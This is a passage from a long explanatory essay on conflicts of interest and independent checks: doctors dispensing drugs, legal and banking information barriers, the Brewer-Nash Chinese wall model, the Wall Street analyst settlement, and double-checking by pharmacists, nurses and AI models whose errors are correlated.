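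This is the pattern one would expect if profit had encouraged useless prescriptions. But the ban applied to almost the whole country at once, so there was no comparison city like Hsinchu or Tainan, and something else that changed in 2000 may have contributed. Nearly three-quarters of patients with viral illnesses still got antibiotics after their doctors stopped profiting from them. Habit, caution and patients' expectations probably account for much of this remaining prescribing.

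The ban didn't make drugs cheaper. *Pharmaceutical Reform In South Korea And The Lessons It Provides* (Kim and Ruger, 2008) reports that the average number of drugs per case fell slightly between 1999 and 2001, from 6.09 to 5.80, while the cost of drugs per episode rose 12%. High-priced drugs made up 26% of outpatient prescriptions at clinics in March 2000 and 34% a year later. The ban removed a reason to overprescribe but didn't encourage doctors to choose cheap drugs, and foreign manufacturers were courting them with gifts and other benefits. A separate change to drug pricing, which began in 1999, makes it hard to say how much of the shift the ban caused.

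As in Taiwan, the government paid for the doctors' cooperation. When doctors threatened to close their clinics, the government raised consultation fees by 72% and prescribing fees fivefold. Despite the doctors' fears, the average clinic's annual income rose from 299 million won in 1998 to 338 million in 2001, while the average pharmacy's rose from 60 million to 305 million.

#### The fall after 2002

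Korean antibiotic prescribing later fell much further. According to *Antibiotic Control Policies in South Korea, 2000-2013* (2016), the share of patients with acute nose and throat infections who received antibiotics from primary care clinics dropped from 72.9% in 2002 to 42.7% in 2013. The ban on dispensing should not get credit for the whole fall. The figures begin two years after the ban, and over the same period the government also reviewed doctors' prescribing, assessed the quality of their care and published the results. The prospect of publication gives doctors a reason to lower their antibiotic rates whether or not they sell drugs.

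Koreans did not take fewer antibiotics overall, either. Kim, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Changes in Antimicrobial Usage Patterns in Korea*, found that use of antibiotics and similar drugs rose from 15.9 to 24.2 standard daily doses per 1,000 people per day between 2002 and 2013. *Antibiotic use in South Korea from 2007 to 2014* describes a downward trend since 2000, but puts Korean use in 2012 at 28 doses, compared with an average of 18 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Doctors may have prescribed fewer antibiotics for the illness the government was measuring and more for others, or they may have recorded some sore throats as something else. Antibiotic resistance did not fall significantly in important bacteria, including a common cause of pneumonia.

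### Smaller and opposite effects in Europe

In Europe, doctors who dispense often work in the same region as doctors who don't. Comparing them directly can mislead, because the two groups have different patients. In Upper Austria, for example, doctors with an on-site pharmacy had 33.2% higher drug costs per patient than other doctors. In *Do Financial Incentives Alter Physician Prescription Behavior?*, Ahammer and Zilic (2017) adjusted for differences between the patients and between the doctors, and found that dispensing doctors' drug costs were 5.9% lower.

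Patients might still have been choosing a doctor by how freely he prescribed, so Ahammer and Zilic also analysed weekends and public holidays separately, when patients see whichever local doctor is on the rota. Dispensing doctors chose slightly more expensive drugs for these patients but were much less likely to prescribe anything, so their costs were again lower. One suggested explanation was that dispensing doctors, who took in about €110,000 a year more than other doctors, felt less need to push sales. However, weekend patients are unusual because they mostly have urgent problems, while the steadiest income from drugs presumably comes from people who take the same pills for years.

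Another Austrian study suggests the opposite. Stacherl, Renner and Weber (2023), in *Financial incentives and antibiotic prescribing patterns*, followed doctors who gained or lost an on-site pharmacy between 2016 and 2019, often because they had moved or a public pharmacy had opened nearby. When these doctors had no pharmacy, their patients received 9.2% fewer antibiotics per consultation than patients of doctors who dispensed throughout.

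Some of this gap may arise because a dispensing doctor's patients leave with the drug in hand, while other patients have to go to a pharmacy, and some never do. Stacherl and colleagues calculated that doctors' prescribing could explain the result only if patients left no more than 4% of antibiotic prescriptions unfilled. Estimates of that share elsewhere range from 1.7% in Sweden to 14.3% in Poland.

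#### Three answers from Switzerland

Swiss estimates disagree even more. Burkhard, Schmid and Wüthrich (2019), in *Financial incentives and physician prescription behavior*, used differences in dispensing regulations and found that dispensing raised drug costs by 52% for family doctors and 56% for specialists, mainly because dispensing doctors supplied more drugs. Trottmann and colleagues compared 101,784 patients in the canton of Zurich in 2013 and found lower drug spending among those who got most of their drugs from a doctor than among pharmacy patients, partly because they used more generics. The patients supplied by doctors used doctors' services more, and total health spending was about the same for both groups. But 59% of the pharmacy patients lived in urban centres, against 15% of the others, so some of the difference in spending may have come from differences between city and suburb.

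Müller, Schmid and Gerfin got cleaner evidence by comparing two groups of doctors before and after a change in the law. Doctors in the cities of Zurich and Winterthur couldn't dispense drugs from 1951 until May 2012, while doctors in the rest of the canton always could. Letting the city doctors dispense raised annual drug costs by 20 to 30 francs per patient, or 4% to 5%, according to the CSS Institute's *Annual Report 2022* (2023). Doctors chose the brands and pack sizes that paid best, but they didn't medicate more patients or give higher doses. Costs didn't rise significantly for patients in managed-care plans, such as those that require people to see their family doctor first, so arrangements other than a ban may be able to limit the incentive's effect.

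I expect this comparison to be closer to the truth than the 52%, because it follows the same places before and after a change that individual doctors didn't control. Doctors who want to sell drugs can choose a canton that allows it, and they may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

#### Brands and pack sizes in England

English doctors also seem to adjust which product they sell. *Do doctors in dispensing practices with a financial conflict of interest prescribe more expensive drugs?* (Goldacre, Reynolds and colleagues, 2019) covers four common types of drug for which more expensive versions work no better. The gap was largest for one group of blood-pressure drugs, where dispensing practices chose an expensive version 10.8% of the time and other practices 2.8%. For stomach-acid drugs, the figures were 1.6% and 1.5%. If dispensing practices had matched the other practices' costs for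 all four types, the NHS would have saved about £7.5 million a year. That is less than a thousandth of the roughly £10 billion the NHS spends each year on primary care prescriptions, although the study left out most drugs.

*Financial incentives and prescribing behavior in primary care* (Bodnar, Gravelle and Gutacker, 2024) covered all prescribing from 2011 to 2018 and estimated that dispensing raised drug costs per patient by 3.1%. It also found that dispensing practices prescribed smaller packs. *Dispensing practices issue shorter prescription lengths compared with non-dispensing practices* (Holdroyd, Loftus and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this for seven drugs with a standard dose. About 85% of dispensing practices' prescriptions for tamsulosin, a prostate drug, were for roughly a month, compared with 53% at other practices, where two-month prescriptions were more common.

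The fee system rewards shorter prescriptions. A practice receives between £2.08 and £2.35 each time it dispenses a drug. A patient who collects a drug every 28 days generates 13 fees a year, twice as many as one who collects it every 56 days, so monthly prescriptions earn the practice an extra £14 or £15 a year per patient for each drug. Weekly prescriptions would earn even more, but dispensing practices wrote fewer of those than other practices did. Some dispensing practices may simply treat a month as the normal length.

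If money is the cause, practices that dispense to more of their patients should differ more from practices that don't dispense. Goldacre and colleagues found this pattern for expensive drugs, and Holdroyd and colleagues found it for short prescriptions. But Bodnar and colleagues found that practices that could dispense to more patients behaved more like those that didn't dispense at all. This complicates the financial explanation but doesn't refute it.

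The effect seems to be much smaller in Europe than it was in Taiwan. Taiwanese doctors earned large margins on drugs that their insurer mostly didn't question, which left them more room to overprescribe.

### What separation costs patients

Separating prescribing from dispensing can mean a long trip for an antibiotic for someone in a remote village, so most of the European exceptions depend on distance. English practices may dispense mainly to patients who live in approved, usually rural, areas and more than 1.6 km from a pharmacy. An Austrian doctor can open an on-site pharmacy if the municipality has no public pharmacy and there is none within 6 km, but loses that right if one opens within 4 km.

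Income from selling drugs may also keep a doctor in the village. In Upper Austria, the average number of applicants for a country doctor's post fell from 5 in 2001 to 1.2 in 2012, and officials have used on-site pharmacies to make these posts more attractive. Banning dispensing there might save a few euros per patient, but the village might lose its only doctor.

Kim and Ruger cite a survey in which Korean patients reported that travel and lost time had made it harder to get care after the reform. But dispensing by doctors can also cause extra trips. Trottmann and colleagues suspected that dispensing doctors write fewer long-term prescriptions, because pharmacies usually fill those, so patients have to come back more often. In their study, patients of dispensing doctors saw a family doctor 3.1 times in six months, compared with 2.7 times for people who used pharmacies.

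People differ on whether the convenience is worth paying for. In 2008, 53.7% of voters in the canton of Zurich supported letting doctors in its two largest cities dispense drugs. Support was strongest in the countryside, where doctors could already dispense them, and both cities voted against the change.

### Changing the margin

A government can let doctors keep selling drugs but make their income depend less on which drug they choose. In July 2024 Switzerland halved the percentage surcharge on drugs like the two painkillers above and evened out the sum added per pack.

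| Factory price of the pack | Seller's surcharges until June 2024 | Seller's surcharges since July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.68 francs | 4.44 francs | 9.22 francs |
| 5.84 francs | 8.70 francs | 9.35 francs |

A doctor who picks the more expensive pack now earns an extra 0.13 francs instead of 4.26. The new rules also set a single surcharge for each group of comparable packs with the same active ingredient, whether original brand or generic (BAG, 2024). The Swiss federal government expected the changes to save about 60 million francs and to increase sales of generics considerably.

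The new surcharges still give sellers a financial incentive to sell drugs, and for cheap drugs that incentive is stronger than before. They may also encourage sellers to use small packs, as the Zurich doctors had already learned to do. Under the old rates, two packs with a factory price of 2.92 francs each together earned the seller 8.70 francs, the same as one pack at 5.84 francs. Under the new rates, the two small packs together earn 18.35 francs and the large one earns 9.35.

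The same surcharges apply in pharmacies, because pharmacists had the same reason to favour expensive drugs. Their own association, pharmaSuisse (2024), acknowledged that the old margins had created this incentive. The association, whose members gain from the increase, also said that the margins on cheap drugs hadn't covered the work involved.

### When the pharmacist prescribes

Moving the sale to a pharmacy removes the conflict of interest only if the pharmacist leaves the choice of drug to the doctor. Korean pharmacists didn't always do so after 2000. Kim and Ruger report that inspectors found 400 irregularities in 2001, including cases where pharmacists swapped drugs without the doctor's consent or wrote prescriptions themselves.

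Korea still allows pharmacists to supply prescription drugs without a doctor's order on islands and in rural areas with no clinic, in places where the clinic and pharmacy are more than a kilometre apart, and in some military zones. Yuk and Han compared 309 pharmacies in these areas with 16,146 elsewhere, using data from 2011 to 2013. After adjusting for differences between the pharmacies and their regions, they found that painkillers and related drugs took a share of spending that was 3.2 percentage points higher in these areas. Steroids averaged 1.1% of spending there and 0.3% elsewhere. Antibiotics showed no clear difference.

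The steroid figure is worrying because steroids can relieve pain quickly but do serious harm over time. But the exempted areas are remote, and Yuk and Han had no data on individual patients' illnesses. Older farmers with bad joints may need more painkillers. The pharmacies there spent about a quarter as much on drugs as the other pharmacies, so a larger share doesn't mean a larger quantity.

Several countries have nevertheless widened pharmacists' powers, largely because they are short of family doctors. Since January 2024, English pharmacists have been able to supply prescription medicines, including antibiotics, for seven common conditions under a scheme called Pharmacy First. In the Australian state of Queensland, a trial that began in 2020 let pharmacists supply antibiotics for urinary infections. The Australian Medical Association objected, partly because the person recommending the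 drug would profit from selling it. Doctors also have a financial interest, since patients treated by a pharmacist may not pay for an appointment. Their objection is still fair, because pharmacists have long made the same argument against dispensing doctors.

At its launch, Pharmacy First weakened the incentive to sell drugs by paying £15 for a qualifying consultation whether or not the patient left with a medicine, and by requiring pharmacists to follow written rules on who could have which drug. A pharmacist with full prescribing rights has more discretion, and guidance from Britain's pharmacy regulator says that prescribing and supply should normally stay separate. In a small shop, the person who supplies the drug is likely to be a colleague with the same employer. She may well catch a dangerous dose, but if the shop was selling drugs that patients didn't need, she would be in much the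 same position as the pharmacists whom Taiwanese doctors hired.

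## Keeping rival clients' information apart

A lawyer or banker with nothing to gain and no side to favour can still do harm just by knowing another client's secrets. Suppose a banker knows that one client will bid no more than $50 a share for a company, and a second client bidding for the same company asks her how much to offer. If she recommends $51, she is using the first client's secret, and if she recommends any other figure, she is giving the second client advice she knows is worse.

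Whether there is a conflict depends on who the clients are. *The Chinese Wall Policy*, a computer science lecture by Young at the University of Texas, gives the example of a product-liability lawyer who consults for American Airlines. She might breach American's confidence if she also consulted for United Airlines, but she could also work for McDonald's without a conflict.

American law firms usually turn the second client away. Banks and consultancies more often accept both clients and put an information barrier between the people who serve them.

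### One lawyer's conflict is the whole firm's

Most American states have adopted versions of the American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers. Under *Rule 1.7* of the model rules, a lawyer has a conflict if her work for one client will be directly adverse to another. She also has one if there is a significant risk that her duties to someone else, or her own interests, will materially limit what she does for a client.

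Clients can often agree to a conflict. The Missouri Courts' *Supreme Court Rules* require informed consent from each affected client, confirmed in writing. But a lawyer can't represent both sides of the same lawsuit even if both agree, and the North Carolina State Bar's *Rule 1.10 Imputation of Conflicts of Interest* warns that other risks may also be too severe for consent to cure. Informed consent can also be hard to get, because a client can't judge the risk without knowing roughly what the lawyer is doing for its rival, and the rival may not want the lawyer to reveal that.

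The duty to former clients is narrower. A lawyer may not act against a former client in the same matter or a substantially related one without that client's consent. A lawyer who once defended American in a suit over a fault couldn't help a passenger sue the airline over the same fault, but she could probably represent a landlord in a dispute with it over office rent.

A conflict that bars one lawyer generally bars every other lawyer at her firm, a rule lawyers call imputation. *Mid-engagement conflicts, lateral hires, firm mergers* (Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly, 2020) notes that the rule is the same for a firm of 1,500 lawyers as for a firm of three. When a partner in San Francisco has a conflict, so do her partners in Boston and Miami, who may never have met her. A comment in the Kansas Courts' *Rule 1.10* describes a firm as "essentially one lawyer" for purposes of loyalty to the client.

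A conflict that comes from a lawyer's private life often doesn't extend to her colleagues. According to the North Carolina State Bar's *Highly Contagious*, they can take the case if her personal interest poses no significant risk to their own work for the client. For example, a lawyer whose house overlooks the site of a planned factory shouldn't represent the builder, but a partner who lives elsewhere probably could.

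Imputation is especially awkward when lawyers change jobs. Suppose a lawyer who has been defending a brewery against one of its suppliers joins the firm that represents the supplier. Under the *Texas Disciplinary Rules of Professional Conduct*, the firm can keep its client if it promptly screens her from the case and gives her no part of the fee. A screen is an information barrier that keeps her from working on the case, seeing its files or discussing it with colleagues. The North Carolina State Bar adds that the firm should generally give notice as soon as it can, describing her earlier work and how the screen operates.

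However, a firm can't use a screen to take on two rivals at once. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Rule 1.10 Imputation of Conflicts of Interest* advises that screening is available only when a lawyer joins a firm, and can't insulate existing members from each other's conflicts. This makes sense because the brewery is no longer the newcomer's client, so she mainly owes it secrecy, which a screen can protect. Two partners with rival clients also owe them loyalty, and the partnership earns fees from both. To go ahead anyway, the firm needs the affected client to waive the conflict, which the American Bar Association's *Rule 1.10* (2023) permits under the same conditions as other consent.

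Even a proper screen requires some trust from the brewery. It can't see what its former lawyer says to her new colleagues over lunch.

### Brewer and Nash's model

In *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, Brewer and Nash (1989) turned the financial firms' approach into rules that a computer could enforce. "Chinese wall" is an older name for an information barrier. British firms had a strong reason to get these barriers right, because the Stock Exchange's requirements for them had the authority of law, and a firm that implemented the requirements correctly had a defence against certain criminal charges.

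Brewer and Nash sorted a firm's information into three levels:

- An object is a file about a single company.
- A company dataset contains all the objects about that company.
- A conflict class contains the datasets of all the companies that compete with each other.

An analyst can open any file first. After that, the read rule lets her open a file only if she has already opened one about the same company, or has opened nothing in that company's conflict class. In the paper's example, the firm holds files on one bank and two oil companies, which gives two conflict classes, banks and oil companies.

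| The analyst asks for | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Oil Company A | Yes | She hasn't read anything yet |
| Bank A | Yes | It doesn't compete with Oil Company A |
| Oil Company B | No | She has read the files of its rival |
| Another file on Oil Company A | Yes | She already knows this company's business |

If she had started with Oil Company B, the computer would have refused her Oil Company A instead. In symbols, let X(o) be the conflict class of a file o, and let Y(o) be the company it concerns. She may open a file r only if, for every file c that she has already opened,

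X(c) ≠ X(r) or Y(c) = Y(r).

The computer therefore has to record what each person has read, much as Sandhu's vouchers had to carry the names of everyone who had handled them. Brewer and Nash imagined an analyst falling ill and a manager wanting a colleague to take over one of the analyst's clients. The colleague can do so only if he has never read a competitor's files, and a list of current permissions doesn't show that.

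The read rule also sets a minimum number of staff. Nobody can see more than one company's files in each conflict class, so a firm with files on five car makers needs at least five analysts. Brewer and Nash proved that a firm needs at least as many people as there are companies in its largest class. It may need more if the analysts choose freely. If each of the five takes a different car maker but all of them pick Oil Company A, none of them can open Oil Company B's files. The firm would then need a sixth analyst, which a manager could have avoided by planning the assignments in advance.

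#### Why there is also a write rule

Even when everyone follows the read rule, information can leak between rivals through a third company's files. Suppose Ann can read the files of Oil Company A and Bank A, and Ben can read the files of Oil Company B and Bank A. If Ann copies Oil Company A's drilling plans into one of the bank's files, Ben can read them there and will have information from both oil companies.

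To prevent this, the write rule lets a user write to a company's file only if the read rule allows her to open it and she can't read confidential information about any other company. Ann can read the files of both the bank and the oil company, so she can't write to either.

Analysts still need to compare companies, so Brewer and Nash allowed everyone to read "sanitised" information, which is disguised so that readers can't tell which company it came from. Disguising it well requires enough data. The average drilling cost at ten oil companies reveals little about any of them, but if the average covers only two, an analyst who knows one company's costs can work out the other's. Brewer and Nash set this problem aside and assumed that adequate disguise was possible, as they said firms had found in practice.

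#### The person, not the program

Brewer and Nash insisted that the restrictions apply to the human user, not to each pairing of a user with a program. Otherwise, an analyst could read Oil Company A's files in a spreadsheet and Oil Company B's in a word processor without breaking the rules, because each program would have handled only one of the rivals. Programs can have their own limits, but only in addition to those on the person running them.

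The model can miss conflicts between companies in different industries. It puts each company in a single class, usually its industry, so an analyst may read the files of both Bank A and Oil Company A. But if the oil company has asked the bank for a loan, each would want to know what is in the other's files. The lawyers' test would catch this case because it depends on whether the clients' interests clash, not on whether they sell the same thing.

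### Sandhu's objection

In *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, Sandhu (1992) argued that Brewer and Nash's model was too restrictive to use. Once a consultant has read the files of two companies, the write rule stops her from writing anything, even if the companies don't compete. Only a consultant with a single client could do any work, and even she couldn't write anything public.

Sandhu blamed this on treating people and programs as the same thing. The write rule helps against a Trojan horse, a program that secretly does something its user didn't intend, such as copying Oil Company A's plans into the bank's files while Ann edits a letter. But Ann herself can still telephone Ben and tell him the plans. Sandhu thought that computer security could do little about dishonesty, and that firms had to trust their consultants.

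He proposed separate rules for the person and the programs. The computer keeps a record of everything Ann has read and uses it to decide which companies she may read about next. But each time she logs in, she chooses a label, such as "Bank A", which also applies to every program she runs in that session. Those programs can read and write the bank's files but can't open the oil company's, so a Trojan horse in one of them can't copy the oil company's information into the bank's files. To work for the oil company, she logs in again under its label. She can also log in under both labels to write a document that draws on both companies' files. Only people with access to both companies' files can read that document.

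This fixes the problem with writing and still tracks the human user, since logging in again doesn't clear Ann's record. Sandhu also wanted newcomers to start with a record of what they had read in other systems, much as lawyers treat a colleague who joins from another firm. This all assumes that each person has exactly one identity in the system, which managers have to ensure. For people, that mostly takes good administration, but it is much less clear whether two sessions of one model should count as two people.

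### Analysts and investment bankers

The best evidence on how well barriers work comes from American banks, where the main worry was pressure on analysts rather than leaked secrets. A bank's investment bankers help companies sell shares or merge, and praise from its analysts can win the bank that business.

In April 2002, New York's attorney general took action against Merrill Lynch, citing evidence that its analysts had been under pressure to please banking clients. State and federal regulators then investigated jointly. According to GAO's *Securities Research* (2012), the regulators alleged that bankers had evaluated analysts, influenced their pay and helped decide which companies they covered. Analysts joined sales presentations in which bankers implicitly promised favourable research.

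Ten firms settled in April 2003 without admitting or denying the allegations. Those against Credit Suisse First Boston, Merrill Lynch and Salomon Smith Barney included issuing fraudulent research. Two more firms accepted similar terms in 2004. The SEC's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003) lists what the original ten agreed to pay.

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
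| Penalties | $487.5 million |
| Repayment of improper gains | $387.5 million |
| Research from independent firms | $432.5 million |
| Investor education | $80 million |
| Total | $1,387.5 million |

Salomon Smith Barney, part of Citigroup, paid the most, $400 million. Two star analysts, Jack Grubman of Salomon Smith Barney and Henry Blodget of Merrill Lynch, also settled without admitting anything. Grubman paid $15 million and Blodget paid $4 million, and the SEC barred both from the industry for life.

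The firms also had to keep analysts and bankers physically apart and give them separate managers, budgets and compliance staff. Bankers could no longer evaluate analysts or influence which companies analysts covered, and analysts' pay could not depend on banking revenue. Analysts had to stay out of efforts to win banking business. The two groups could communicate only for limited purposes, such as letting an analyst help the firm vet a deal.

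#### Did the barrier hold?

The settlement firms mostly complied, as far as inspectors could tell. Industry examiners checked their compliance 36 times from 2005 to 2010 and found faults on eight occasions, five of them over disclosure. But one firm admitted that its system had failed to block electronic messages between analysts and bankers for nearly nine months.

Inspectors can't see everything, either. An investor group told GAO that analysts and bankers could talk outside the office. Two of the independent monitors who reviewed the firms acknowledged such limits, but their reports suggest that physical separation reminded both groups not to talk. Analysts' pay could also still depend on the whole firm's profits, so an analyst who upset a big banking client might lose some of her bonus.

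In a separate case in 2010, the SEC alleged that a firm had failed to stop its investment-advice subsidiary from misusing its analysts' unpublished research. The chief compliance officer responsible for the barrier between the two businesses worked for both.

#### Did the advice change?

Analysts became less optimistic, going from 35 "buy" recommendations for every "sell" at one point before the reforms to 3 for every "sell" by June 2003. But the decline began in mid-2000, when technology shares were collapsing and before any of the new rules existed, so it isn't good evidence that the settlement worked.

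Comparing analysts whose banks had business with a company to other analysts covering it is more informative. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) found that after the reforms, analysts with such ties were no longer more likely to issue optimistic recommendations, but were still reluctant to issue pessimistic ones. Recommendations also became less informative overall. Many firms had replaced five rating grades with three, which left analysts fewer ways to distinguish a good share from an excellent one.

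In *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias*, Larocque (2017) describes a study with two co-authors that compared the twelve settlement banks with other banks from 1998 to 2009. They measured each analyst's rating against the median rating for the same share, which removes the effect of a falling market. The bias towards banking clients fell by as much as 81% at the settlement banks. It remained strong at other banks, even though new industry-wide rules also limited bankers' influence there.

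The bias that remained at the settlement banks came from analysts who had worked there before the settlement. New analysts showed none, and by the end of the period the bias had disappeared. At the other banks, old and new analysts were both biased. Larocque attributes the difference to the fact that banks regulators had punished could expect to lose more from biased research. But the settlement was also stricter than the industry rules in some respects, so we can't tell from the study how much of the change came from the barriers and how much from fear of another penalty.

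A later American law, the JOBS Act of 2012, let certain analysts be more involved when a company first sold shares to the public, but kept the limits on how firms paid them. *The consequences to analyst involvement in the IPO process* found that these analysts' first reports became more optimistic and less accurate. Investors who bought after those reports lost over 3% by the company's next earnings announcement. This suggests that limits on pay aren't enough once analysts work closely with the people selling the shares. The result fits the earlier experiments, in which agents on a fixed fee still favoured their own side.

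#### Did biased advice hurt investors?

Whether analysts' conflicts of interest mislead investors seems to depend on the investor. In *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter*, Agrawal and Chen (2008) found that share prices and trading responded less to advice from analysts with conflicts, even during the technology bubble. They also found that shares did no worse over the following year when the conflict was larger. They concluded that these analysts couldn't systematically mislead investors.

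A market can discount biased advice overall while some investors still follow it. Another study that GAO reviewed found signs that biased recommendations had transferred wealth from individual investors to institutions. Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research* describes research on 3,563 "top picks" from 1999 to 2016, the shares that analysts recommended most strongly. The companies picked were more likely to be banking clients, but their shares were also better investments than ordinary "buy" recommendations. Institutions avoided the bad picks, but individual investors didn't. Institutions pay for research and can question the analyst directly, while individuals usually see only the report.

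### The end of the settlement

The banks eventually asked to be released from the settlement's remaining terms, including the communications firewall that Ropes & Gray describe in *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025). They argued that newer rules had made them unnecessary. The SEC agreed in *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025), citing a 2015 industry-wide rule on conflicts between analysts and bankers. A federal judge granted the request on 16 December 2025, according to NYU SEED's *SEC v. Morgan Stanley & Co. Incorporated*.

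Larocque's findings give some reason to doubt that industry-wide rules can replace the settlement, since the earlier rules did little at the banks bound only by them. But her data end in 2009, so they can't show how well the 2015 rule works. That rule may also change, since FINRA, the industry body that wrote it, listed streamlining its research rules among its priorities in October 2026.

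## What a second check adds when checkers share blind spots

A second check requires someone to review a colleague's work before it takes effect, unlike an information barrier, which keeps people out of each other's files. The check adds less when two checkers have correlated failures, meaning they miss the same faults more often than they would by chance.

### The chance that both miss a fault

Suppose two pharmacists check the same prescriptions. The first misses a share m₁ of the faulty ones and the second a share m₂. For any one fault, let X₁ be 1 if the first pharmacist misses it and 0 if she catches it, and define X₂ the same way for the second. The product X₁X₂ is 1 only when both miss the fault, so its average is the chance that both miss. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far the two vary together:

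P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + covariance.

The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. Something that is 1 with probability m and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(m(1 − m)), which gives

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

If each pharmacist misses 10% of faults, the first term is 0.01 and the square root is 0.09.

| Correlation ρ | Chance that both miss | Missed out of 1,000 faults |
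|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 |

One pharmacist would miss 100 of the 1,000. A second pharmacist whose misses are independent of the first's would catch 90 of those, but if their misses have a correlation of 0.5, she would catch only 45. The correlation can also be negative. If one pharmacist is best at spotting wrong doses and the other at spotting dangerous combinations of drugs, together they may catch more errors than they would if their misses were independent.

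Pharmacists who never speak to each other can still miss the same faults, because some faults are harder to see. Suppose nobody misses four faults in five, and each pharmacist independently has a 50% chance of missing the fifth. Each then misses 10% of all faults, and both miss the same 5%, so the correlation between their misses, ρ, is about 0.44.

In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written separately also fail independently. Engineers had hoped they would, because a computer running several versions could then outvote a faulty one. According to *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026), the experiment showed that the versions' failures were correlated. Programmers who never meet may still find the same part of a problem hard, or misread the same vague sentence in their instructions.

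### Pharmacists who catch doctors' errors

Some of the best results for a second check come from hospital pharmacists, whose training differs from a doctor's. *A new approach on assessing clinical pharmacists’ impact on prescribing errors* compared prescribing errors in a surgical intensive care unit before and after clinical pharmacists began working there. Errors fell from 14.1 per 100 monitored medications to 5.1 and then 3.3 in two later phases. Potentially severe errors fell from 9.9 per 100 to 1.8. The most common error, failing to prescribe a drug that the patient needed, dropped from 361 cases to 82.

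The study compared the unit only with its own past, so other changes may have contributed to the improvement. Some of it probably came from doctors learning, because errors also fell during the first phase with pharmacists. Doctors agreed with about four in five of the pharmacists' suggestions, so either the pharmacists raised some false alarms or the doctors rejected some good advice.

Other studies count the errors that pharmacists catch. *Prescribing errors in electronic prescriptions for outpatients intercepted by pharmacists* reports more than 500 in three months at a Chinese women's and children's hospital, 76 of them severe. *Resolution rate of prescribing errors after advice from a specialised hospital pharmacist* covers 145,574 prescriptions, of which a pharmacy technician picked out 1,914 for a pharmacist to examine. The pharmacist found 448 errors, and 94% of those the researchers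 could follow up were corrected.

These counts show that pharmacists catch real errors, but we can't calculate m₂ or ρ from the counts because they leave out the errors that pharmacists missed. If doctors and pharmacists shared a blind spot, the hospital would record fewer errors and might look safer.

### Why two nurses often add little

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain high-risk drugs before a patient receives them. One comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications with one nurse checking and 2.12 with two. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the second nurse stopped about 29% of the errors that one nurse would have let through. The researchers who made the comparison doubted that such a small effect mattered to patients.

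*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found a 30% lower risk of omitted doses with double-checking. But it also cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence of lower error rates overall. Most of the studies in that review did not define an independent check or look into how often nurses made one.

*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, reports research by Westbrook in which nurses carried out over 90% of the required double-checks, but only about 1% of those checks were independent. "Primed" checks, in which the second nurse already knows what the first one found, brought no significant benefit.

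Suppose a patient needs 2.5 ml of a drug and the first nurse mistakenly calculates 5 ml. She holds up the syringe and says, "Five ml, agreed?" Her colleague sees 5 ml and signs. If the colleague had started from the prescription, she would have had to calculate the dose herself and might have got it right. Seeing the first answer pushes ρ towards 1, even if both nurses are good at arithmetic.

Relying on a colleague weakens a double check in a different way, by raising each checker's miss rate. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes* lists diffused responsibility among the known objections to double-checking. If each nurse takes less care because the other will look, and both miss rates rise from 10% to 30%, together they miss 9% of errors even when ρ is 0, barely fewer than the 10% one careful nurse would miss alone. If ρ is 0.5, they miss 19.5%, almost twice as many as she would.

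Sometimes the second person hardly checks at all. In a simulation described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff carried out a median of one of the seven steps in a double-check. The most common step was checking the dose, which only 48% did. Hospital staff may also disagree about what a second check covers. *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration* describes an English hospital trust that meant the second signature to confirm the patient, the drug and the pump settings. The nurses who discussed it with the researchers thought it confirmed only what was in the bag or syringe, so a wrong pump setting could have passed with two signatures.

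### How often AI models make the same mistake

AI models learn from much of the same text, and developers train them in similar ways, so using two models may not give two independent opinions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in one dataset, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In another dataset, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

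These percentages show how often comparing two models' answers would fail to reveal a problem when both are wrong, since two different answers would alert someone. They aren't values of ρ, which depends on how often both models are wrong. Models from the same developer agreed more often on wrong answers, as did more accurate models, even from different developers. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated link, chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time when both were wrong.

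On questions about Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the others often outvoted it.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured ρ by asking models to judge which of two responses was better and comparing the verdicts with trusted answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If each judge has an error rate of 8%, the formula gives a 4.8% chance that two of them are both wrong, about seven times the 0.64% expected from independent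 judges. Hossain and colleagues measured a ratio of 7.7.

Choosing a judge from another company made little difference. Among six leading models, the average correlation was 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among the three from Google. The correlation between the leading models and small open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, was only 0.07, but the small models were wrong about a third of the time. The table below puts these averages into the formula, assuming the first judge is wrong 8% of the time.

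| Second judge | Its error rate | ρ | Both judges wrong | Second judge wrongly disagrees with the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | 8% | 0.56 | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Small open-weight model | 34% | 0.07 | 3.6% | 30% |

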